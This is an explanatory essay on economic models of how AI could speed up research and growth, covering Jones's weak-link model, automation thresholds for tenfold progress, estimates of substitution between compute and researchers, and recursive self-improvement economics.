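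Perfect machines at half the tasks thus have the same effect as ordinary machines at all of them, but only because of the numbers chosen. In a laboratory where machines do half the tasks and people cost a hundred times as much, perfecting the machines would raise progress by only 21%, while extending them to every task would multiply it by 30. The human tasks account for almost all the cost, so making the machine tasks free saves little. When machines do half the tasks and θ is −1, the two ceilings are equal at C = 4. Full automation has the higher ceiling when C is above 4, and perfect machines have the higher ceiling when it is below.

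At the other extreme, if machines match people on cost (C = 1), full automation adds nothing, because the laboratory would just replace a $4 person with a $4 machine.

The figure of 2.25 is probably too high for a laboratory like the one in the running example. Jones assumes that machines are as good, on average, at their new tasks as at their old ones. In practice, people tend to automate the easiest tasks first, so the remaining tasks are usually harder for machines. If machines were twice as cost-effective as people at the new tasks, instead of four times, full automation would multiply progress by about 1.5.

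A published spending share is enough to estimate the gain from smarter machines but not the gain from automation. Suppose two laboratories each spend a third of their budget on machines, which do 40% of the tasks in one and 80% in the other. Perfect machines would multiply progress by 2.25 in both. Full automation would multiply it by 1.44 in the first and 5.76 in the second, even though the second has fewer tasks left to automate. The second laboratory's machines must be much better value, because they do twice as many tasks for the same share of the budget.

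### Better machines at more tasks

Neither change on its own can do much more than double the laboratory's progress. Corollary 6 combines them:

[λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b)

The first term inside the brackets covers the machine tasks. It grows as machines take on more work and shrinks as they improve. The second covers the tasks people keep, and only automation reduces it. For the running laboratory, the price of a unit of research becomes:

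((1 − ρ/2)/√λ + ρ)²

Dividing $2.25 by this price gives the following multiples of today's progress:

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.19 | 2.51 | 3.41 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 4.14 | 6.81 | 9 |
| 75% | 1.78 | 8.11 | 19.8 | 36 |
| 90% | 2.04 | 14.0 | 59.2 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

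The two changes strengthen each other. Making the machines ten times better gives the laboratory a factor of 1.68, and automating half of the human tasks gives 1.44. Multiplying these gives 2.4, but making both changes together gives 4.1. Better machines make each newly automated task more valuable, and with fewer human tasks limiting the work, further improvements to the machines have a larger effect.

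When machines have become a hundred times better and have taken over 90% of the tasks people do today, people do only 5% of the laboratory's tasks but receive 51% of its budget. Automating that last 5% would nearly quadruple the rate of progress, from 59 times today's rate to 225 times.

These large figures again assume that microscopes and buildings improve along with AI. Jones notes that the multiples are harder to reach if they don't. Suppose AI starts with half of the machine tasks and takes over human tasks as before, while the other machines stay as they are. Unlimited AI that took over 25% of people's tasks would then multiply progress by 2.25 instead of 4. At 90% the ceiling would be about 18 instead of 225. At 100% it would be 36 instead of infinity, because a laboratory with no human tasks left would still have to pay for its instruments.

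### What a tenfold acceleration requires

"Transformative AI" commonly means AI that would change the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, a definition Jones takes from a 2016 article by Holden Karnofsky for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Economic growth became roughly 10 to 20 times faster with the industrial revolution than before 1700, so Jones sets the threshold at a tenfold increase in the rate of progress of whatever outcome Z one cares about. The number is a convention, and he invites readers to substitute their own.

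For the example laboratory, tenfold progress means cutting the price of a unit of research from $2.25 to $0.225. If machines were perfect and free, only the human tasks would cost anything, and the price would be ρ², where ρ is the share of present tasks that people keep. Setting ρ² = 0.225 gives ρ = 0.474. Tenfold progress therefore requires people to keep less than about 47% of their present tasks (Jones rounds this to half), however capable the machines are.

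Below that threshold, the required improvement in machines falls quickly at first:

| Share of present tasks that people keep | Improvement in machines needed for tenfold progress (λ) |
|---|---|
| 45% | About 1,000 |
| 40% | 116 |
| 30% | 24 |
| 20% | 10.8 |
| 10% | 6.4 |
| None | 4.4 |

In Jones's round figures, a tenfold acceleration requires machines to be 100 times better if people still do 40% of their old tasks, but only 10 times better if people do 20%. If the laboratory is close to the threshold for that acceleration, automating another 5% of the human tasks can help as much as making machines nine times better. Once people do only a fifth of their old tasks, automating the rest does much less to reduce how good the machines must be. A tenfold acceleration therefore needs extensive but not complete automation, and the machines need not be extraordinary if they can do a wide range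 of tasks.

The 47% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. With the same spending share and θ = −½, people could keep about 70% of their tasks and the field could still reach tenfold progress. With θ = −2, they could keep only 32%. If AI leaves half of the original machine tasks unimproved, as in Corollary 4, the limit at θ = −1 falls to 22%. It is much more certain that a threshold exists than where it lies, because there is one for any θ below zero.

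The threshold also applies to a fixed budget. In this model, doubling the budget doubles progress, so a field that made five times as much progress per dollar could make ten times as much in total by spending twice as much, as long as wages and prices did not rise.

Speeding up the whole economy tenfold is harder still. Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields then hold back the economy. Suppose research made half of all industries improve ten times faster and did not affect the rest. Overall growth would jump at first, but the improving industries' products would become so cheap that people would spend a shrinking share of their income on them. Growth would then gradually fall back towards the rate of the slow industries. Farming, for example, improved enormously and became a small part of the economy. People now spend more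 on restaurant meals, which still need cooks and waiters, than on computers.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles I. Jones (2026) also concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains will take longer to arrive. In his example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

### The country of geniuses

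In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive within one to two years (reported in Fortune, 2026). Benjamin Jones treats the geniuses as a very large λ. He concludes that they would not produce a tenfold acceleration if θ is −1 and more than half of people's research tasks cannot be done on a computer.

Under a fixed budget, the laboratory's gain depends only on how much work the geniuses do per dollar. If they did a hundred times as much work per hour as today's AI but cost ten times as much per hour, the laboratory would gain as if λ were 10, not 100.

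Suppose people at a drug company do ten equally weighted tasks, of which four are reading, designing, coding and writing, and six involve handling cells, animals and patients. If Amodei's geniuses take over the first four and machine productivity per dollar rises a hundredfold, progress speeds up by a factor of 5. Unlimited productivity would raise that only to 6.25. But the geniuses can also direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. If they take over two of the practical tasks too, people keep 40% of the tasks, and the same hundredfold improvement speeds up progress by a factor of almost 10.

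This example depends on counting tasks, so Amodei and Jones may disagree more about robots than about intelligence. Amodei's guess that major biological discoveries could come ten times as often roughly matches Jones's bar for transformative AI. At θ = −1 and a constant budget, reaching that rate would require biologists to hand over more than half of their present research tasks to machines. That is a strong claim about laboratory work, and Amodei's appeal to the geniuses' intelligence does not establish it. The claim isn't absurd, but an automated laboratory would be better evidence for it than a higher score on a biology exam.

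Jones expects the gains from more capable AI to vary by field. Nearly all the work in pure mathematics or software design is cognitive, so very capable AI could multiply progress enormously. Drug development and particle physics rely more on experiments, so the gain there could be modest even with superintelligence.

### Why 2.6% growth would matter

Jones also argues that AI can matter without speeding up progress tenfold. He proposes the term "economically meaningful AI" for systems that speed it up by much less, perhaps by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5.

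Jones's example is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that comes from getting more out of the same labour and capital. It has grown by about 1.8% a year since the industrial revolution. At that rate, the standard of living rises nearly 15-fold in 150 years. At 2.6%, it rises nearly 50-fold. Jones compares this with three industrial revolutions. But the difference would appear slowly. After ten years of faster growth, people would be 8% richer than at the slower rate, and after thirty years 26% richer.

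Raising growth from 1.8% to 2.6% means multiplying it by 1.44, which is the ceiling from Corollary 4. AI would therefore have to become infinitely good at its present tasks to reach this target without further automation. A little more automation makes the target much easier to reach. If AI in the example laboratory became ten times better at its half of the machine tasks and also took over one in ten of the human tasks, progress would rise by a factor of 1.45.

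Jones's example needs an extra 0.8 percentage points of annual growth for 150 years, which would be hard to keep up. The model gives the initial jump in the rate of progress, but that jump fades if the difficulty parameter φ is below 1. To sustain the faster growth, AI would then have to keep improving or spreading. Even at its peak, in the 1990s and 2000s, information and communication technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth, according to *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*.

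### A ceiling for the whole economy

*Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a Brookings paper by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, finds a ceiling in a model of ordinary production. Kording and Marinescu divide work by whether it needs a physical presence, whereas Jones divides it by whether a person or a machine does it. Their physical sector includes surgery and classroom teaching, however much thought these take, and their intelligence sector includes anything that someone could do remotely.

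The physical sector combines workers with equipment to produce P. The intelligence sector combines workers with AI to produce I. Workers can move freely between the two. Total output is a weighted version of the generalised mean that Jones uses:

output = [τP^θ + (1 − τ)I^θ]^(1/θ)

τ is the weight on the physical sector, and θ measures how strongly each sector limits the other. If θ is below zero and I grows without limit, I^θ approaches zero and output approaches τ^(1/θ) × P. In the paper's baseline case, τ is 0.2 and θ is about −0.67, so output cannot exceed about 11 times P. As output nears that limit, more intelligence adds almost nothing.

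Kording and Marinescu treat the physical sector as nearly stationary because AI is changing so much faster. They cite an estimate that the price of getting AI to do a given task halves about every six months. Capital used in the US economy grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, and the workforce grows more slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, a decline of only about 5% a year.

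The gains flatten much as they do in Jones's model. If AI had taken over every task in the intelligence sector and all workers had moved to the physical one, then with the baseline values, ten times as much AI would multiply output by 2.2, a hundred times as much by 2.9, and an unlimited amount by 3.2.

Nobody has measured τ, so the height of this ceiling is not a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose 0.2 because it illustrates a pattern in which wages rise and then fall as automation spreads. They also test values from 0.1 to 0.35, and the gain from unlimited AI falls from 6.9 to 1.9 across that range. They had no direct estimate of θ either, so they borrowed an estimate of how easily manufacturers substitute machines for workers. If people could readily replace physical goods and services with virtual ones, θ would be above zero and there would be no ceiling. Virtual substitutes work for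 some services, such as some teaching, but not for others, such as hip operations.

The Brookings model differs from Jones's mainly in what automation can achieve. In Jones's model, a laboratory can raise its ceiling by automating more tasks, and the ceiling disappears once machines that keep improving do everything (Corollary 6). In the Brookings model, automating every intelligence task still leaves a ceiling, because the physical work remains. The closest match in Jones's model is the laboratory with no human tasks and a ceiling of 36, where unimproved instruments do a quarter of the work. In both models, the highest accelerations require better robots and instruments as well as better thinking.

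Kording and Marinescu support their view with evidence that research productivity, the progress made per researcher, falls by 8–10% a year across fields, even though researchers have far more computing power than before. This fits the idea that intelligence saturates, but productivity would also fall if each field's remaining problems were harder (a low φ). In that case, more intelligence might be what researchers need, whereas if physical work is the constraint, most of it would be wasted.

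Their model also doesn't represent research explicitly and holds the efficiency of the physical sector fixed. If a laboratory used AI to design a robot that did twice the work at the same cost, P would rise, and the ceiling on output would rise in proportion.

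## How strongly the slowest tasks limit research

Most of the multiples in the previous section assume that θ is −1 and that people keep many of their present tasks. They support a broader argument that even unlimited intelligence would speed up research only modestly. It has four premises:

1. Research needs many different tasks, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another.
2. Weak tasks limit the whole strongly, with θ near −1.
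3. AI leaves a sizeable share of the tasks to people or to ordinary instruments.
4. The list of tasks stays the same.

Jones defends a low θ with data and historical examples. He leaves open how many tasks AI will take over in each field, and his model takes the list of tasks as given.

### Whether one task can stand in for another

Jones suggests asking whether a single mistake can ruin a project, an idea he takes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. If it can, θ is 0 or lower. This test can't distinguish θ = 0 from θ = −1, which have very different consequences. At θ = 0 the generalised mean becomes the geometric mean, which has no ceiling. If half the tasks became a million times more productive, the geometric mean would rise a thousandfold, while the harmonic mean (θ = −1) would only double. Jones therefore also asks whether progress exploded when some important task became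 vastly easier. If it didn't, θ is probably well below 0.

Researchers do substitute some tasks for others. Whitfill and Wu point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an AI laboratory short of computing power can design its experiments more carefully or try ideas at small scale first. They also give the sceptics' reply that somebody must eventually test the ideas in large, expensive runs. Both points may be right, if thought can easily replace the first few experiments but can hardly replace the last few. A single value of θ cannot describe that, because the formula assumes that substitution is equally easy at every point.

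Machines can replace people at individual tasks even if the slowest tasks limit research. In the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes within each task, while the tasks themselves are complements. For example, a spreadsheet can do all of a clerk's arithmetic, but more arithmetic can't replace the interviews that supply the numbers.

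### An estimate from teams of people

The figure of −1 comes from a 2019 study of science and invention by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They used a production function like the one in Jones's model, treated differences between teammates as the variation in inputs, and estimated the θ that best explained the results.

Suppose one researcher's work typically has an impact of 10 and another's 40. Leaving aside any general advantage of working together, joint work with an impact of 25 would match the ordinary average, or θ = 1. An impact of 20 would match θ = 0, and 16 would match θ = −1. The lower θ is, the more the weaker member determines the result. Ahmadpoor and Jones analysed hundreds of fields separately and concluded that θ is below 0 in every one and about −1 in the median field.

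The pattern holds across so many fields that it is good evidence weaker members hold teams back. It is less clear that the same θ describes research tasks, because people choose their collaborators and decide how much time to give them. If a star lends her name to a junior colleague's project but does little work on it, θ will look too low. It will look too high if she redoes the colleague's weak analysis herself.

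Jones acknowledges that the study varied people, not machines, and replies that the same analytic principles apply. The method does carry over, but the estimate of θ is harder to transfer because machines can improve much more than people differ. In the example above, one researcher has four times the impact of the other. With θ = −0.5, their predicted joint impact would be 17.8 instead of 16, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. But if half the tasks became unlimited in output, with the effort on the rest unchanged, progress could double with θ = −1 and quadruple with θ = −0.5. An error in θ that hardly matters for describing teams of scientists could therefore halve or double a forecast about AI.

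### Compute and researchers in AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu studied inputs that are closer to the question about AI, estimating how easily research staff and computing power (compute) can substitute for each other. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The method infers σ from how companies' purchases responded to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that could easily replace researchers with compute should have bought far more compute per researcher. If the relative price of a researcher doubles, compute per researcher rises by a factor of 1.4 when σ is 0.5 and by a factor of 6 when σ is 2.58. The companies' purchases implied a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

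Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ using the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its best model, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute used to train its models. They made this change because, as an AI company's best models grow, it needs larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. The estimate dropped to −0.10. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

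Neither result is very reliable. AI companies bought more compute partly because larger models kept performing better, and in the first calculation this can look like a response to price. Calculating compute prices differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

The second calculation has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

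*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, possibly using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers and the same computers would reveal little about θ. If the two inputs matter equally and doubling both doubles progress, doubling the researchers alone multiplies progress by 1.33 at θ = −1 and by 1.41 at θ = 0. Few managers could tell those apart. Ten times as many researchers would multiply progress by 1.8 at θ = −1 and by 3.2 at θ = 0, a much clearer difference, but hardly any manager has seen a team grow tenfold with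 the same computers.

### Putting the estimates on one scale

The relation σ = 1/(1 − θ) puts these estimates on the same scale as Jones's.

| Source | Inputs compared | σ | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadpoor and Jones, median field | Members of a research team | 0.5 | −1 |
| Whitfill and Wu, total compute | Research compute and staff | 2.58 | 0.61 |
| Whitfill and Wu, different compute prices | Research compute and staff | 0.89 | −0.12 |
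| Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | Number of large experiments and staff | About 0 | Minus infinity |
| Jones and Tonetti, assumed value | Tasks in the whole economy | 0.3 | −2.3 |

The possible gain from better machines depends heavily on σ. In the laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines, making them perfect at their present tasks could multiply progress by at most 1.8 if σ were 0.3, by at most 2.25 if σ were 0.5, and without limit if σ were 1 or more.

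Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 after looking at how easily businesses substitute capital for labour. They cite a review with an average estimate of 0.3 and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat such estimates as an upper limit on σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, a business buys more of them for the tasks they already do and also gives them new tasks. The estimates include both effects, so they overstate how well one task makes up for another.

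*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a baseline σ of 0.61 for the tasks in AI research, which corresponds to a θ of −0.64. Tadepalli took the value from a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, and he considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. Other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, but he notes that they rely on estimates of substitution between capital and labour across the whole economy, so their agreement on a σ near one half is weaker evidence than it seems. The team study is the only separate evidence for that value, and the one attempt to measure σ inside AI companies gave contradictory results.

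### Amdahl's law

Jones also argues from Amdahl's law, a rule about computer speed that works like the shopping trip by horse or car in the first section. A faster chip shortens only part of a program's running time. Overall speed is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts, which is the formula with θ = −1.

The harmonic mean appears whenever times or costs add up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies it to a program with two necessary processes. If AI keeps improving only one of them, the total cost approaches the cost of the other, so an initial burst of progress stalls.

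Amdahl's law therefore makes θ = −1 a natural value for steps done one after another. It applies less well to steps that can overlap, as when a laboratory analyses last month's results while waiting for cells to grow. Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same, but people with faster computers often run larger jobs.

### Regressions and telescopes

Some research tasks have already become far easier. Jones says that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. If a lifetime is 40 years of work, the computer is about five million times faster. Economists' understanding of the economy has not improved by anything close to that factor, and Jones takes this as a strong sign that θ is low.

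But the conclusion depends on how much of economists' work was inverting matrices before computers. If it was half, θ = 0 would imply that progress had become more than 2,000 times faster, which is absurd. If it was 5%, θ = −1 would imply a gain of about 5%, and θ = 0 would imply only a doubling, which nobody measures progress in economics well enough to rule out. The example therefore counts against θ = 0 only if inverting matrices was a large part of the work. It almost certainly wasn't, because economists without computers ran small regressions or worked on something else rather than devote their careers to one regression.

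Telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers are even more dramatic cases, since Jones describes them as virtually infinite improvements on human senses. Astronomy did not become infinitely fast, so other tasks must limit it. Yet these instruments also show how much a field can gain when a machine removes its worst bottleneck. With θ below 0, zero output at one task means zero progress, so someone studying objects too faint for the naked eye makes no progress without a telescope, however clever they are. An instrument can make progress possible in such a field, a far larger gain than the model gives for improving a task people already do.

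The size of the gain also depends on the outcome being measured. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed its field if the outcome Z is knowledge of protein shapes, but it improved one step among many if Z is survival from a particular cancer. In his 2026 talk, Jones compared research to walking down a corridor of closed doors and said that such systems put labels on the doors. GNoME, another DeepMind system, suggested ten times as many stable materials as people had known, but researchers still have to find out which are useful. These cases show that success at one task does not automatically improve the final product. It is too early to infer much about the eventual gain, because a drug based on a protein structure published in 2021 may still be in testing.

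### Cheap computing and slow growth

The previous section compared a 10^17-fold increase in the calculations a dollar buys with a rough tripling of productivity. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones similarly notes that desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times more productive.

Such contrasts are weaker evidence of severe bottlenecks than they seem. At θ = 0, if computers' share of income is 3%, each 1% improvement in computers raises output by 0.03%. A 10^17-fold improvement would then multiply output by 10^(17 × 0.03), or about 3.2. Productivity roughly tripled over the past five decades, so θ = 0 would fit if computers were responsible for all of that growth. They surely weren't, which suggests that θ is below 0, but the comparison alone cannot show how far below. The large contrast mostly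 reflects computers' small share of the economy.

Spending on computers is more informative. If θ is below 0, businesses should spend a smaller share of their income on computers as computers get cheaper, unless they find new tasks for them. Jones and Tonetti found that information technology's share of income in the US private business sector rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0% even though the amount of computing power grew rapidly.

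Suppose computing became a thousand times cheaper while that share fell from 4.3% to 3.0%. If computers had been used for the same tasks throughout, this would imply a σ of about 0.95, or hardly any bottleneck. But computers also spread to many new tasks, which raised the share, so the true σ must be lower. This evidence supports the view that tasks are complementary, but it doesn't establish that σ is 0.3 or 0.5. A more precise estimate would require counting the new tasks.

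### How much work AI leaves to people

Even with a low θ, gains stay modest only if people keep a large share of the tasks. Tadepalli's model of AI research gives a simple ceiling. Suppose a fixed group of researchers concentrates on the tasks that only people can do, while AI supplies unlimited work on all the others. Compared with the same people working without AI, the group can do at most this many times as much research:

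(1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the ceiling is 4 if half the tasks require people, 100 if a tenth do, and 10,000 if a hundredth do. Jones and Tonetti assume stronger bottlenecks (σ = 0.3), which lower these ceilings to about 2.7, 27 and 720.

The limit on research can therefore keep rising even if AI never takes over every task. In Tadepalli's model, a few tasks always remain for people, but the limit grows without bound as the share of those tasks shrinks. Reaching such a limit would also take an enormous amount of AI work, and not every researcher could usefully move to the last few tasks. For example, if one person decides whether a clinical trial is safe to continue, a thousand programmers can't all move into that job.

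Whether the remaining share stays large depends mostly on the field. The replication tests and the drug company described earlier suggest that it could shrink quickly for work on a computer and slowly for work with animals or patients. Better scores on written tests are weak evidence of progress in the second kind of work. A laboratory could check this premise by recording every year who or what did each step of its projects.

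### When a new method replaces a slow step

The list of tasks can grow or shrink. New tools may create new work for people, as in the particle-physics example that Jones takes from Bronwyn Hall. Amodei instead expects that, over the long run, AI will find ways around the steps that now hold research back.

Jones and Tonetti describe such changes by keeping the tasks fixed and letting people invent new procedures for them. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, but they first did it by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Output from this same task has risen enormously.

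In medicine, the fixed task might be to establish that a drug is safe, while the procedure could change from animal studies to tests on human cells. Describing tasks this way makes the fourth premise almost true by definition, but it weakens the overall argument, because the ceiling on what perfect machines can achieve holds only if people remain as slow as before at everything else. In the laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines, perfect machines raise progress by a factor of 2.25. If they also invented methods that halved the cost of every human task, the factor would be 4.5. Each further halving would double it again, whatever the value of θ.

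Sceptics can reply that inventing a new method is itself research with slow tasks. Before doctors can rely on a blood test instead of waiting to see how long patients survive, someone must compare the test with actual survival, which takes years. This objection is strong against forecasts for the next few years but weaker over decades, because researchers make the comparison once and then use the faster test in every later trial. Amodei's argument therefore depends on how many slow steps researchers can replace in this way, and he gives examples but no estimate.

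A rise in θ means that plenty of one kind of work has become a better substitute for a shortage of another. For example, θ would rise if accurate simulations let chemists run half as many experiments and learn just as much. Research could also speed up without a rise in θ, because machines took over more tasks or people got better at their own.

Economists could look for such a change by repeating the estimate from research teams separately for each decade. Researchers running benchmark studies could vary the effort on each task, as Jones proposes, and repeat the experiment on the same tasks with each new generation of AI. If AI work kept getting cheaper and took a growing share of research budgets without being used for new tasks, that would also suggest θ is above 0.

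The existing evidence about people suggests, if anything, the opposite. In his talk, Jones described a 2025 study in *Nature* by Hill and colleagues, which found that researchers' work had less impact the further they moved from their usual subject. This penalty was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s. It seems to have become harder for one specialist to stand in for another. An AI system that has read the literature of every field may not have the same difficulty, so the trend among people is a poor forecast for machines. But it does show that time alone has not made research more flexible.

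### A second average across the economy

Research in one field can speed up a great deal without speeding up the economy as much. Jones's "double bottleneck", described in the previous section, applies the same kind of average twice, first across the tasks within each field and then across fields. He sees the same pattern in health. People depend on many organs, so a cure for cancer would still leave them exposed to heart disease and dementia.

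When half of all industries improve ten times faster, as in the previous section's example, the second average takes effect over decades. Suppose productivity was growing by 1.8% a year everywhere, the fast and slow industries start with equal shares of spending, and σ between them is 0.5. Overall growth then jumps to 9.9%, but falls to about 6.8% after ten years and 2.1% after fifty as spending shifts towards the slow industries. Growth stays several times faster than before throughout the first decade, so this kind of bottleneck limits how long a boom lasts more than whether one happens.

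To estimate how such limits have worked in the past, Jones and Tonetti divided US productivity growth since 1950 into a general part and an extra part from machines improving faster than people. In private business, productivity grew by 1.2% a year. The general part contributed about −0.1 percentage points, so the extra part accounts for all of the growth.

Yet better machines alone would have raised productivity only a little. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, 87% of the later productivity growth would have disappeared. Productivity would have risen by about 12% by 2023, instead of more than doubling. A σ well below 1 would produce this pattern, but the result isn't independent proof of one, because the calculation assumes a σ of 0.3.

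In their account, a business usually automates a task once a machine is just as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. If AI follows this pattern, economic growth will respond some years after automation, so a small early effect would not show that the eventual effect is small.

The measurements are rough. Jones and Tonetti found no existing record of which tasks machines had taken over in each period, so they built one by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this step "heroic" and warn that their numbers may change. They also assume that the tasks passing to machines have, on average, above-average labour costs.

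They then used these estimates to project growth in a model where automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private business sector, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. No real economy could do that, but the result shows that weak links in this model can delay an explosion in growth without preventing it. The explosion happens only when machines take over the last human tasks.

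Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the weight economists give weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that growth will be less constrained than economists expect. Bayesian Investor expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the economists' fastest scenario, because he expects automation to come sooner.

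Even the fast scenario bases its pace of automation on the computer industry's past, when people designed the machines and decided where to use them. If AI could do much of that work, automation might spread faster than it ever has. But it would still have to reach slow industries as well as fast ones, and the record since 1950 has no example of automation spreading that quickly in every industry at once.

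## Smarter researchers compared with more researchers

In Jones's model, a laboratory gains as much from an AI system that does twice the work as from one that costs half as much. Two copies of a mediocre system can therefore replace one system that is twice as productive. This is reasonable for sorting images of cells but less plausible for choosing a research question, where a hundred mediocre suggestions may be worth less than one good one.

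### Whether enough students can replace an expert

The standard growth model, from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, also assumes that enough less productive researchers can replace a leading one. It adds all researchers into one quantity of effort, weighting each person by productivity. If a leading researcher is 50 times as productive as a first-year student, 50 students can replace her, and if she is 50,000 times as productive, 50,000 students can.

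Tadepalli finds the standard model implausible for AI research because it implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system would match a strong one.

Crowds can sometimes replace experts. Suppose an expert has a 50% chance of solving a problem and each student has a 1% chance. If the students work independently and anyone can recognise a correct answer, 69 of them together have the same chance as the expert.

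Suppose the problem has ten steps, those chances apply to each step, and nobody can tell whether the work is right until the end. The expert succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and a student about once in 10^20. Matching one expert would take roughly 10^17 students. That number is finite, as the standard model requires, but there aren't that many people. If the students could check each step before starting the next, 69 would be enough again.

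The number of students that equals one expert therefore depends heavily on how easily people can check partial work. Attempts to make a program run faster are fairly easy to check because people can time each one, but a choice of research direction is harder to check because it may take years to learn whether it was a good one.

Tadepalli replaces the single quantity of effort with two, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power, so higher efficiency has the same effect as more copies. The table below uses his formula with σ = 0.5 to show research effort as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

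| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times as much | 3.6 | 11 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.0 | 93 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times human labour raises research effort by 10%. With AI labour at 10 times human labour, extending AI's capability from half the tasks to 90% triples research effort. But when AI supplies no more labour than people do, greater capability adds nothing, because the laboratory only spreads the same computing power over more tasks. More AI labour and greater capability cannot replace each other, so Tadepalli argues that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research needs both.

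His model represents people more crudely, treating human researchers as interchangeable, so it makes no distinction between Radford and a student either. It also treats ability at each task as all-or-nothing, whereas real AI systems often do a task badly and sometimes do it well on a second attempt.

### An exponent for ability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* keeps a single quantity of AI labour. Its formula from the first section, with g in place of a, is:

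effective AI labour = capability^g × number of copies

The paper puts g, the value of a 1% gain in capability measured in extra copies, at about 0.15 to 0.3. It bases this range on estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of how far using more computing power to run a model can make up for using less to train it.

Those values apply when capability is e raised to the power of a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One extra point on the index is then worth as much as having 16% to 35% more copies, and ten extra points are worth as much as having 4.5 to 20 times as many copies.

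The exponent looks small only because of the scale used to measure capability. If the paper had defined capability as e^(score/10), the same evidence would have given a g of 1.5 to 3, but a point on the index would still have been equivalent to 16% to 35% more copies. Whether g is above or below 1 therefore means little until people agree on how to measure capability.

The estimate is weak because it divides one study's result by another's, and the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models. Benchmark answers are also usually easy to check, which makes repeated attempts more useful than they would be in much research. A g taken from benchmarks may therefore understate the value of ability.

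A laboratory would also need to know the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. Each extra point on the capability index raises total research effort by g times that share. If the share were 10% and g were 0.2, the increase would be 2%. The paper found almost no data on the share.

Estimating g means comparing a good AI system with a slightly better one. Surveys of how much faster researchers work with AI instead compare having AI with not having it. The paper suggests measuring the productivity gains from extra capability with a randomised trial. A company could run one fairly cheaply by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, though it might not want to keep half its staff on the older model.

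The formula also assumes, contrary to Tadepalli's objection, that extra copies can make up for any shortfall in capability. With g at 0.2, a system 30 points behind on the index needs about 400 times as many copies to do the same research. This substitution may work for speeding up code but not for finding a new theory. According to the paper, the true relation depends on "the returns to intelligence", which researchers understand poorly. The full relation matters little for a small improvement, where only the local slope counts, but it matters more for one as large as a country of geniuses.

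### What extra researchers duplicate

Adding researchers has its own diminishing returns, which the duplication parameter ω describes. The table shows how much faster progress becomes as a field adds people of the same ability.

| Number of researchers multiplied by | Progress multiplied by, ω = 0.5 | Progress multiplied by, ω = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 32 |
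| 1,000 | 32 | 178 |

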